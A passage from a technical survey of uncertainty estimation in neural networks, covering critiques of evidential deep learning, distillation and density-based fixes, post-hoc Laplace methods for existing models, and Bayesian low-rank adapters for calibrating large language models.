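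The formula describes the global minimum with unlimited data. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) derives the same target and shows that, on a finite training set, a network that minimises the loss exactly on every example gives evidence ν to the observed label and none to the others. With three classes and λ = 0.01, the reported ignorance u is then 3/103 = 0.029 at every training input. An input with η = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) whose observed label is the first class gets Dirichlet parameters (101, 1, 1), so the output does not show the ambiguity either.

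A squared-error loss also leads to a fixed target, but one without a simple formula. The theorem does not cover deep evidential regression, the original Prior Networks (which take the KL divergence in the opposite order), or a variant that uses Fisher information.

### Uncertainty that stays flat as data grow

The experiments agree with the theory. Shen, Ryu and colleagues trained evidential networks on datasets of different sizes and measured mutual information on held-out test data. Accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. Changing λ changed the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, even though the randomness in the labels was the same. Both patterns also appeared on a small artificial dataset of two-dimensional clusters.

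A team that plans to collect labels until the reported ignorance falls below a threshold may find that, on familiar inputs, it was below the threshold from the start or never falls below it, depending on λ.

A third experiment varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and measured the average AUROC for detecting four sets of unfamiliar images. Detection consistently improved as λ decreased. This is hard to explain if λ represents how much evidence a label provides, because nothing about a photograph of a cat makes its label equivalent to 10,000 observations. The result makes more sense if a small λ trains the network to produce very large outputs on familiar images, which leaves more room for lower outputs on unfamiliar ones.

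### Ambiguous inputs that look unfamiliar

The theorem applies the penalty to the whole predicted distribution, whereas Sensoy and colleagues remove the correct class's evidence before computing it, so the formula doesn't describe their method exactly. In their method, the best output at a given input still doesn't depend on the number of examples, because the loss is an average over examples. Unlike in the theorem, though, the total evidence varies with how mixed the labels are.

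Two cases with two classes and the log loss of the mean show the effect. If both classes are equally likely at an input, the log loss depends only on the ratio of the two parameters and is lowest when they are equal. Reducing all the evidence to zero keeps them equal and removes the penalty, so the optimum is (1, 1) and u = 1, however many labels the training data contain there. This value indicates complete ignorance, although all the uncertainty at that input is aleatoric. If every label at an input is of the first class, the penalty never applies to the evidence for that class, so the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows, and u approaches zero.

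*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* reports this confusion in trained networks and attributes it to the penalty, which reduces evidence wherever classes overlap. The total evidence therefore reflects how often the network misclassifies each class. In some text-classification tasks with the language model BERT, the total evidence alone predicted a text's class about as accurately as the classifier did. The effect was weak or absent in Prior Networks and one other method that trains on unfamiliar examples. Someone who uses the original method to choose cases for human review may therefore be selecting inherently ambiguous ones, for which more data would not help.

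### Evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If the Dirichlet distribution doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, its good results on unfamiliar images need another explanation. Shen, Ryu and colleagues point to energy-based detectors, an existing type of classifier with an extra training goal. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's raw scores. The extra goal is to keep the energy below one threshold for familiar inputs and above another for unfamiliar ones.

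An evidential network does nearly the same thing with S, the sum of its Dirichlet parameters. With three classes and λ = 0.01, training pushes −ln S towards about −ln 100 = −4.6 on familiar inputs. If the training set includes unfamiliar examples with a uniform target, it pushes −ln S towards −ln 3 = −1.1 on those. λ plays the same role as the energy thresholds of a detector, which the developer has to choose by hand.

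To test this reading, the team replaced the KL divergence with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's outputs and those of the target parameters (1 + ν for the correct class, 1 for the others). This loss has no Bayesian interpretation, yet networks trained with it detected unfamiliar images about as well as those trained with the KL divergence. The Dirichlet theory behind the usual loss therefore seems to contribute little to detection.

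The loss on labelled examples also doesn't determine what the network outputs far from the data. On the artificial clusters, a network trained only with the expected cross-entropy and the KL penalty, a method called Belief Matching, could not separate the region with data from the region without. Adding unfamiliar examples or a density model made this possible. On photographs, however, Belief Matching scored higher than the methods with these additions. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average AUROC of mutual information over four unfamiliar sets was 0.943 for Belief Matching, 0.918 for Posterior Networks and 0.760 for Prior Networks, which had trained on CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar examples.

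The paper attributes the poor result for Prior Networks partly to batch normalisation, because removing those layers improved detection. A version of Posterior Networks with a two-dimensional z showed that the density model gave high uncertainty in empty regions, as intended, but the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images among the familiar ones.

### Whether any loss can reward an honest report

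Two papers by the same three researchers argue that a better loss would not solve the problem as long as the network learns from ordinary labels.

The first paper, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022), starts with losses that have no penalty. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. The expected cross-entropy is 0.664 for the Dirichlet parameters (7, 3), 0.616 for (70, 30), and approaches 0.611 as the parameters grow in the same ratio. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7, and the result would be the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. This happens because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions, so spreading probability over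 several predictions cannot lower the loss.

Bengs and colleagues also studied losses with an entropy term, and set two requirements. The expected uncertainty must fall as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the distribution must shrink to a single point. They claimed that a very small λ violates the first requirement and a large λ violates the second. Shen, Ryu and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated at one point to be 0. It is minus infinity, because a uniform density on an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which falls without limit as w shrinks to 0. With this correction, the claim about small λ no longer holds. The claim about large λ becomes stronger, since every positive λ violates the second requirement because the fixed target α₀ + νη(x) has a positive width.

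The later paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, considers losses in general. It asks whether proper scoring rules, which reward honest probability forecasts, have an equivalent one level up. A forecaster holds a belief Q about what the class probabilities are, reports a distribution Q̂, and receives a loss L(Q̂, y) once the label y is known. Under the belief Q, the expected loss is

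E_{p∼Q} E_{y∼p} L(Q̂, y)

The paper concludes that there seems to be no meaningful loss for which reporting the true belief is always best. For example, a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair and one who thinks every bias is equally likely both give heads a probability of one half. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for both of them, so no loss can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

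Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish these beliefs, because the chance of two heads is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 when every bias is equally likely. But most training sets contain only one label for each image. A classifier therefore has to use information from similar inputs, and how much it uses depends on assumptions that do not come from the labels. Bengs and colleagues concluded in 2022 that learning about epistemic uncertainty appears to require a prior, which then influences the result.

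Shen, Ryu and colleagues argue that the 2023 result has limited applicability because evidential methods minimise a KL divergence between distributions. This is a good objection for methods whose training data include a meaningful target distribution, but it is weaker for the standard losses. Their KL divergence is only another way of writing a loss that compares a prediction with a single label, and the 2023 paper covers that kind of loss.

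### Comparison with repeated training

Judging whether a Dirichlet distribution has the wrong width requires a reference to compare it with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* It is the distribution of predictions for one input that we would get by drawing many new training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary model on each. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which data the model was trained on.

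For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, an ordinary model predicts the observed frequency. Across repeated samples, its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.046 with 100 tosses and 0.0046 with 10,000. The posterior, which a Bayesian might prefer as the reference, narrows at the same rate in this example.

Jürgens and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, an evidential loss averaged over the predicted distribution is minimized when that distribution concentrates on a single point, and a loss applied to the average prediction has no unique optimum. They also prove that, when a penalty is added, some value of its weight λ gives an optimum different from the reference distribution. This proof leaves open whether another λ might match. But because the target is fixed, no single λ can match for every amount of data, since a λ that gives the right width for 100 tosses gives the wrong one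 for 10,000.

They also point out that many users have not noticed this problem because detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing examples to label depend only on how inputs rank by uncertainty. A score that is only good for ranking can't support a statement such as "the probability of this class lies between 0.6 and 0.8", because the width of that interval must also be right.

### Distilling many networks into one

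The most direct fix is to train the network on a target that does depend on the data. In distillation, the developer trains many ordinary classifiers and records their class probabilities for each training input. A single evidential network then learns the Dirichlet distribution that makes those probabilities most likely. The uncertainty comes from disagreement among the classifiers, and the evidential network only learns to reproduce it in one run per prediction.

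Earlier methods produced the classifiers by training an ensemble from different random starting points or by applying dropout to one network. Shen, Ryu and colleagues propose Bootstrap Distillation, which trains each classifier on a different random 80% of the training data. As the dataset grows, the classifiers agree more on familiar inputs. In the paper's test, the distilled network's mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, while that of the standard evidential methods did not.

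This answers the objection about sample size, and it avoids the problem with scoring rules because the network learns from lists of probabilities instead of single labels. But the spread still depends partly on how the developer splits the data. Large subsets overlap, so they resemble each other more than fresh training sets would. For example, the average of coin tosses varies only half as much across random 80% subsets as across fresh samples of the full size, while across 50% subsets it varies by the right amount. The uncertainty therefore falls at the right rate as the dataset grows, but its size may need correction.

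The table gives the AUROC of mutual information with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The number of networks includes the distilled one.

| Method | Networks trained | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny-ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 1 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Dropout distillation | 2 | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
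| Ensemble distillation | 101 | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 101 | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

Bootstrap Distillation averaged 0.949, compared with 0.943 for Belief Matching. Belief Matching needed only one network and did slightly better on house numbers and corrupted images. On a task like this, a team that only wants to flag unfamiliar inputs would gain little from the extra training that Bootstrap Distillation requires. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 0.757 and Belief Matching 0.706.

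Training 100 classifiers, each on 80% of the data, takes about 80 times as much computation as training one on all of it for the same number of epochs. Distillation therefore keeps the fast predictions of evidential learning but needs far more computation for training. In trials with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 classifiers, detection improved with more classifiers, especially on CIFAR-100. Distillation also fits the Dirichlet distribution only on the training inputs, so the loss does not guarantee that the network will reproduce the classifiers' disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

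### Evidence from the density of the data

Carlotti and colleagues keep training cheap by replacing the constant ν with an estimate of how much data lies near the input. Their method outputs

α(x) = α₀ + n d(x) η̂(x)

where n is the number of training examples, d(x) is the estimated density of the training inputs at x, and η̂(x) contains the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. With 10,000 examples, a density of 0.01 and η̂ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the evidence is 100 and the parameters are (71, 21, 11). Where the density is 0.000001, the total evidence is only 0.01 and the prediction is almost uniform. Doubling the dataset doubles the evidence.

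If the classifier and the density model both converge to the truth, the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows, which answers the sample-size objection. The method doesn't need an evidential loss, since the developer trains the classifier and the density model separately, and the classifier can even be a random forest. With a Posterior Network, the developer trains all the parts together and needs one density model per class.

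The absolute amount of evidence is still somewhat arbitrary, because a density depends on the units of the input. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres divides both the density and the evidence by 100. The problem grows with the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 experiment measures density in a space of 640 features computed by the classifier, and stretching each feature by 1% would reduce the density by a factor of about 580. AUROC would not change, because the ranking of inputs by total evidence would stay the same.

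On CIFAR-10, the method was much better than the older evidential methods and close to a deep ensemble. LAMOST is a set of telescope spectra in which galaxies and quasars were the familiar classes and stars were the unfamiliar one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 images | AUROC, house numbers | LAMOST accuracy | AUROC, stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 | 49.6% | 0.493 |
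| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 | 73.3% | 0.532 |
| Density-informed counts | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 | 89.3% | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 | 89.3% | 0.743 |

Carlotti and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Removing the density model lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to about 0.50, no better than chance. Removing the classifier did not change it, so all the detection comes from the density model. Removing n changed neither accuracy nor detection, but it made the predictions on familiar images far too uncertain. Their Brier score, the summed squared error of the class probabilities, rose from 0.098 to 0.765.

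These results support using the method as a density-based detector that also moves predicted probabilities towards uniform on unfamiliar inputs. They don't show that the width of the Dirichlet distribution is right, because none of the scores compares it with a posterior or with the results of repeated training. Like a Posterior Network, the method can miss unfamiliar images whose learned features resemble those of familiar ones.

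### A different name for the same quantity

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend evidential learning as a Bayesian method while accepting that its uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. A full Bayesian treatment of such a network has three layers of uncertainty: in the label given the class probabilities, in the class probabilities given the weights, and in the weights given the data. Evidential learning fixes the weights and so leaves out the third. Liu and colleagues argue that the reported ignorance u measures the second, which they call distributional uncertainty.

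For large S, they show that the mutual information of a Dirichlet distribution with K classes is approximately

(K − 1)/(2S)

For (71, 21, 11) this approximation gives 2/206 = 0.0097, and the exact value is 0.0096. Since u is also inversely proportional to S when the prior strength is constant, the two measures rank inputs in nearly the same order. When the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more strongly, u, mutual information and variance moved together. This agreement follows largely from the formulas, so it is weak evidence that S has the right value. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble followed a different trend, which supports the view that evidential uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about the weights.

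Liu and colleagues also propose a training scheme in which the strength of the prior changes with the evidence and the weight of each label changes between epochs. The weight depends on a chosen constant and on the evidence the network has produced so far, with no term for the number of training examples. The scheme gives the penalty a derivation that earlier schedules lacked, but it does not resolve the objection about sample size.

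Its detection results were mixed. The area under the precision-recall curve for u was 92.6% on house numbers, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier evidential method, although the new method's result varied by about 6 points between runs. On CIFAR-100 it was 85.4%, compared with 87.7%.

Other researchers accept the objection and use evidential learning anyway. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict clicks on search results from an item's relevance and its position on the page, learning a distribution for each. They show that their training objective reaches its maximum when every distribution collapses to a point. Following Meinert and colleagues, they treat the learned spread as a useful proxy.

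## Applying intrinsic methods to a model built for another purpose

Many users receive a model that is already trained, which is too late for most intrinsic methods. Canal and colleagues advise considering only post-hoc techniques for a trained model, and warn that methods built into a model will probably affect its performance on its original task. This leaves the Laplace approximation as the main candidate, but a trained model may not meet its requirements either.

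### Six checks before choosing a method

Someone with an existing model can rule out methods by asking six questions in order:

1. Can they read the weights? If not, no intrinsic method works on that model.
2. Can they retrain it? If not, standard variational inference and evidential training are impossible.
3. Do they have the training data? The Laplace approximation needs them to measure curvature.
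4. Was the training loss a negative log-likelihood? If not, its curvature does not describe a posterior.
5. Can they differentiate the output with respect to the weights? All four methods in the table rely on gradients.
6. May the predictions change? If not, the method must leave the original prediction in place and report uncertainty beside it.

| Requirement | Variational inference | Full Laplace | Last-layer Laplace | Evidential training |
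|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Yes, to learn a mean and spread for each | Yes, as the centre of the Gaussian | Last layer only, plus the features it receives | Yes, to train them on a new loss |
| Retraining | Yes, because ordinary training learns no spreads | No, because it keeps the trained weights | No, because it keeps the trained weights | Yes, because ordinary training leaves the total evidence undetermined |
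| Training data | Yes, to compute the expected log-likelihood | Yes, to compute the curvature | Yes, to compute the last layer's curvature | Yes, with labels, and sometimes with unfamiliar examples |
| Original loss a log-likelihood | No, because the new objective includes one | Yes, to give the curvature a meaningful scale | Yes, to give the curvature a meaningful scale | No, because a new loss replaces it |
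| Differentiable model | Yes, to train means and spreads | Yes, to compute curvature and linearise | Last layer only, because the rest stays fixed | Yes, to train on the new loss |
| Freedom to change predictions | Yes, because training moves the weights | No, if linearised with the variance kept separate | No, if linearised with the variance kept separate | Yes, because training moves the weights |

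For the usual losses, the Gauss–Newton matrix depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so a user who has only the inputs can still compute it. A sample of the inputs may be enough if the user knows the size of the full training set, which is needed to scale the curvature. For example, curvature summed over 5,000 of 100,000 examples has to be multiplied by 20.

The Laplace approximation depends on the scale and shape of the training loss. Multiplying a loss by 10 leaves the best weights and every prediction unchanged, but it multiplies the Hessian by 10 and so divides the Laplace variances by 10. Only a log-likelihood fixes this scale. The hinge loss used by support vector machines, max(0, 1 − yf) for a label y of ±1 and a score f, causes a different problem. It consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero except where they meet. The Gauss–Newton matrix is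 then zero, and the Laplace approximation returns the prior, however much data the model was trained on.

### Uncertainty about a different prediction

The owner of a model usually wants to know how far to trust the prediction it already makes. Averaging over sampled weights produces a different prediction, and the spread of the samples describes the uncertainty of that one. If the weights have mean w* and covariance Σ, the average output is approximately

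f(x, w*) + ½ tr(∇²f(x, w*) Σ)

The second term is zero if the output is linear in the uncertain weights, but a neural network's output usually isn't. Suppose an object detector predicts the logarithm of a car's length and outputs ln 4, so the box is 4 metres long. If uncertainty about the weights gives the logarithm a standard deviation of 0.3, the average length is 4e^0.045 = 4.18 metres. The sampled lengths are therefore spread around 4.18 metres rather than the 4 metres that the original detector predicted.

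Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, raise this objection to methods that average over samples. They object similarly to evidential regression, because training with a new loss moves the predictions away from the original model's. A linearised Laplace approximation keeps the 4-metre box as its mean, with a standard deviation of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 metres.

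Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, define a separate measure for a given model. For the averaged prediction, epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information. For a deployed network with weights w, it is the average divergence between that network's prediction and those of other plausible networks:

∫ KL(p(y|x,w) ‖ p(y|x,w′)) p(w′|D) dw′

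The aleatoric part is the entropy of the deployed network's prediction. The table gives both parts for a two-class example in which half of the plausible networks give the first class a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.1.

| Prediction in use | Probability of the first class | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over networks | 0.45 | 0.413 | 0.275 |
| Deployed network from the first half | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.681 |
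| Deployed network from the second half | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.573 |

A deployed network that outputs 0.8 predicts the first class, but the average predicts the second. Showing the mutual information of 0.275 next to the network's 0.8 would understate that prediction's epistemic uncertainty by more than half.

With this formula, a user can sample weights without changing the model's output, because the samples are used only to measure how much other networks disagree with the model. The samples must still fit the training data. Weights drawn from a Laplace approximation often don't fit it, which would exaggerate the disagreement.

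For classification, linearisation preserves the raw scores, but averaging changes the probabilities. With three or more classes, it can also change which class is most likely. An owner who must keep the original probabilities should therefore report the variance of the scores separately.

### Five existing models

Users who can reach a classifier only through a web interface may not know its training data, or even whether one model or several produce the answer. In *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020) conclude that they can't estimate epistemic uncertainty in this setting, because it concerns parameters they can't access. They instead use an extrinsic method that puts a Dirichlet distribution around the returned probabilities, and describe the result as aleatoric uncertainty only. A user could also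 train a network to imitate the service and fit a Laplace approximation to the copy, but that would measure uncertainty about the copy rather than the original classifier.

A tree ensemble fails the differentiability check. A decision tree compares a feature with a threshold, and moving an age threshold from 50 to 51 changes nothing if no training patient's age falls between them. The loss is flat between patients' ages and jumps when the threshold passes one, so its curvature doesn't show how well the data determine the threshold. The values at the ends of the branches do have a posterior if the thresholds are fixed, but it ignores uncertainty about the thresholds. A random forest's trees are trained on different resamples of the data, so their disagreement can be measured without retraining. This isn't possible with boosted trees, because each tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones.

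A rule-based score, such as a checklist that adds points for symptoms, may have no training data. If experts chose the points, there is no likelihood from which to compute a posterior over them. A user who has recorded outcomes can fit a two-parameter logistic regression from score to risk and compute the posterior over its parameters. This posterior shows how uncertain the risk is at each score, but not whether the points are right.

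If the outputs of an approved medical or industrial model may not change, variational inference and evidential training fail the second check, and averaging over Laplace samples fails the last. A linearised Laplace approximation can pass all six if the original outputs are still displayed. A hospital that bought the model probably lacks the training data needed to compute the curvature, but the manufacturer can compute it once and supply it with the model. If staff then send high-variance cases to a specialist, the clinical procedure changes even though the model's outputs don't, so the procedure needs its own test.

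Scientific models that stand in for a simulator usually fail the retraining check because retraining takes too much computation. Neural operators, which are networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations, are one example. In *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026) consider methods that act during training too computationally demanding for large problems on irregular meshes. Other researchers have fitted last-layer Laplace approximations to operators that were already trained.

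The likelihood is the weak point here. A deterministic simulator has no noise, so the model's errors are systematic, and neighbouring mesh points tend to share them. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 simulations with 10,000 points each. A likelihood with one factor per point treats these as 10 million independent observations. If all the points in a simulation carried the same information, the posterior's standard deviation would be 100 times too small in the directions the data determine. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues warn that in function spaces, a slightly wrong prior can make the posterior concentrate on a wrong solution. They instead model the frozen operator's errors directly. An owner who can still run the simulator can check any interval against new solutions.

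### An object detector

Object detectors can pass the first five checks and still be hard to use with a Laplace approximation because they produce many outputs at once. Zhang and colleagues tested CenterPoint, which finds objects in laser scans from cars. It produced an average of 97.3 boxes per scene, each with nine numbers for position, size, heading and velocity. Linearisation needs a separate backward pass for each number, about 876 per scene, and took 10.6 seconds.

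Their faster method, MC-GLM, draws ten weight changes η from the Laplace Gaussian and runs the network with a tiny fraction ε of each. The scaled difference

[f(x, w* + εη) − f(x, w*)]/ε

approximates J(x)η, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The covariance of the ten differences estimates J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, which is the covariance from exact linearisation. This takes 11 runs of the network however many boxes there are. It took 0.54 seconds, about the same as Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7.5 metres in that time, so the passes would have to run in parallel to be useful on the road. The curvature matrices for the output layers took 173 megabytes, and those for the whole network 651, although the detector itself takes only 35.

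The quality of the estimates is less convincing than the speed. Of the boxes that overlapped too little with the true box, the new method marked 40% as uncertain, compared with 14% for exact linearisation. A faithful approximation should have scored about the same as the exact method, though Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as an improvement. Rounding may have contributed to it, since single-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, and the new method's share was 40% with ε = 10⁻⁷ but only 1% with ε = 10⁻³.

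The reported scores also imply that the method marked many accurate boxes as uncertain. They correspond to about 363 uncertain boxes in every 1,000, 34 of them inaccurate, and 637 certain boxes, 51 of them inaccurate. The error rate was therefore about 9% among uncertain boxes and 8% among certain ones, so the warning would hardly help a driver or a planning system.

The variances may also be far too large, because the paper's formula averages the curvature over training examples instead of summing it. This can't be seen from the scores, because the uncertainty threshold was set to the average uncertainty.

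Filtering also makes it harder to compare boxes across sampled networks. Detectors typically discard boxes with low scores and keep only one from each group that overlaps heavily. If one network scores a box 0.52 and another scores it 0.48, a threshold of 0.50 removes the box from only the second network's list, and the two lists no longer match. A very small ε avoids most such changes, but the variance then describes how a box would move, not whether it would disappear. A pedestrian the detector missed has no box and therefore no variance. Estimating uncertainty before filtering keeps the number of outputs fixed, but the developer then has to decide how to carry the uncertainty through the filter.

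### Language models with Bayesian adapters

Almost nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large language model, and a covariance matrix for all its weights would be far too large to store. Researchers therefore apply Bayesian methods only to the last layer or to small adapters added during fine-tuning. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that these methods should also help most in fine-tuning, because it uses far less data than pretraining and fine-tuned models are often overconfident.

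The usual adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, while W₀ has 16.8 million. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over some or all of the entries of A and B, and averages predictions over that distribution. The table compares four designs for models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

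| Method | When it is fitted | What varies | Added parameters | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | After fine-tuning | All entries of A and B | None, but it stores curvature matrices | 1, plus backpropagation |
| BLoB | During fine-tuning | Every entry of A | About 1.6 million | 10 |
| ScalaBL | During fine-tuning | 8 numbers per adapted matrix | 912 | 10 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | After fine-tuning, without gradients | Every entry of A, with one overall scale | 1 fitted number | 10 |

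Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian to about 6 million adapter weights in Llama2-7B. For each thin adapter matrix, one curvature factor is 8 by 8 and the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix, so they store a low-rank version of the larger factor. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions. On Winogrande-small, a two-choice test of common sense, the ordinary fine-tuned model had a negative log-likelihood of 3.15, far worse than the 0.693 from guessing. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.60 and cut the calibration error from 31.2% to 2.1%.

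Treating only the output layer's adapter as uncertain helped much less, leaving a calibration error of 22.8% on Winogrande-small. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the error was 16.1% for the ordinary model, 15.8% with the output layer's adapter alone and 6.4% with all the adapters. Fitting the approximation added about 1–5% to fine-tuning's memory use and 2–14% to its time, even though the team computed the curvature ten times as often as necessary.

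Prediction takes much more memory. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues could not run Laplace-LoRA for a 32-billion-weight model on an 80-gigabyte processor, even when they compressed the weights and processed one question at a time (*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, 2025).

*BLoB* (2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to the entries of A while B keeps single values. ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, reduces the number of random quantities much further by inserting a short vector s between the two matrices:

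W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

Only s has a distribution, with a mean and a spread for each of its 8 entries. The 7-billion-weight model has 57 adapted matrices, so the method adds 57 × 8 × 2 = 912 parameters. For a 32-billion-weight model the method adds 2,064, whereas BLoB adds about 5.2 million. The table gives calibration errors from their tests on Qwen2.5 models. ARC-Challenge is another set of school science questions.

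| Method | Winogrande-small, 7B | ARC-Challenge, 7B | OpenBookQA, 7B | Winogrande-small, 32B | ARC-Challenge, 32B | OpenBookQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.1% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Three separate adapters | 19.1% | 10.1% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 13.3% | 37.9% | 1.9% | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| BLoB | 7.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
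| ScalaBL | 8.9% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 5.0% | 2.3% |

Laplace-LoRA did well on two datasets but made calibration much worse on ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy there was 85.3%, compared with 89.0% for the fine-tuned model it started from, so averaging changed some of the answers despite the linearisation. Ordinary fine-tuning was much better calibrated on the larger model than on the smaller one, and the variational methods had less room to improve it. ScalaBL's small parameter count doesn't make predictions faster, because the method still runs the whole network ten times for each one.

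### Adding noise to a finished adapter

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with a trained adapter, possibly one trained by someone else. The method rewrites BA so that the columns of B are perpendicular, with lengths d₁ to d₈, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to row i of A. Multiplying by B cancels the division by dᵢ. For example, with σ = 0.01, columns of length 2 and 0.5 give standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02 in A, but both contribute noise of size 0.01 to the full weight matrix.

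A binary search then finds the largest σ that changes performance on a small "anchor" dataset by no more than a set tolerance, by default a 0.3% change in negative log-likelihood. The search used 500 training examples and at most five rounds. With the same batch size as fine-tuning, it took 1,203 seconds on the smallest dataset and 1,452 seconds on the largest, compared with 338 and 6,489 seconds for fine-tuning itself.

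On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the noise to an ordinary adapter reduced its calibration error on ARC-Challenge from 16.4% to 11.6%. Adding it to means learned by BLoB reduced the error from 12.4% to 6.5%. The better result therefore depended on variational training, although adding the noise did not require any.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search has the same solution as variational inference with a weighted KL penalty. Each penalty weight has a matching tolerance, but only a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of examples, corresponds to ordinary variational inference. A fixed tolerance of 0.3% doesn't generally match that weight. If the loss rises with the square of σ, doubling the tolerance makes the distribution 41% wider, even with the same data. The search is a practical way to choose a noise level, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine the width of the resulting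 distribution.

Later designs change which part of the adapter varies. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off rank dimensions, while *BaRA* (2026) adjusts the rank to the input. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) makes the noise depend on the input and reports better accuracy as well as good calibration. When BaLoRA predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty tracked the errors more closely than that of an ensemble of adapters.

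### When Bayesian adapters help

Temperature scaling can provide much of the improvement in calibration, and it needs a validation set but only one network run per prediction. When Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data for tuning, temperature scaling cut the negative log-likelihood on Winogrande-small from 2.75 to 0.68, while Laplace-LoRA cut it to 0.66. Across all six datasets, Laplace-LoRA's negative log-likelihood was between 0.01 and 0.05 lower than that of temperature scaling.

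Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They point out that several standard tests leave an adapter little to learn. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a Bayesian adapter mostly uses a lot of computation to calibrate the original model. On Winogrande, Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores when the training set was small, but the scores of all methods converged as it grew.

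The same benchmark includes medical images with heavy added noise. On these, ordinary fine-tuned models still made wrong predictions with high confidence, while the Bayesian adapters became more uncertain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The strongest evidence for Bayesian adapters comes from active learning, where each round added ten labels. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a better negative log-likelihood than the ordinary models. But averaging predictions can improve this score even with the same training examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better examples.

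### Uncertainty outside the adapter

All these methods compute

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B|D) dA dB

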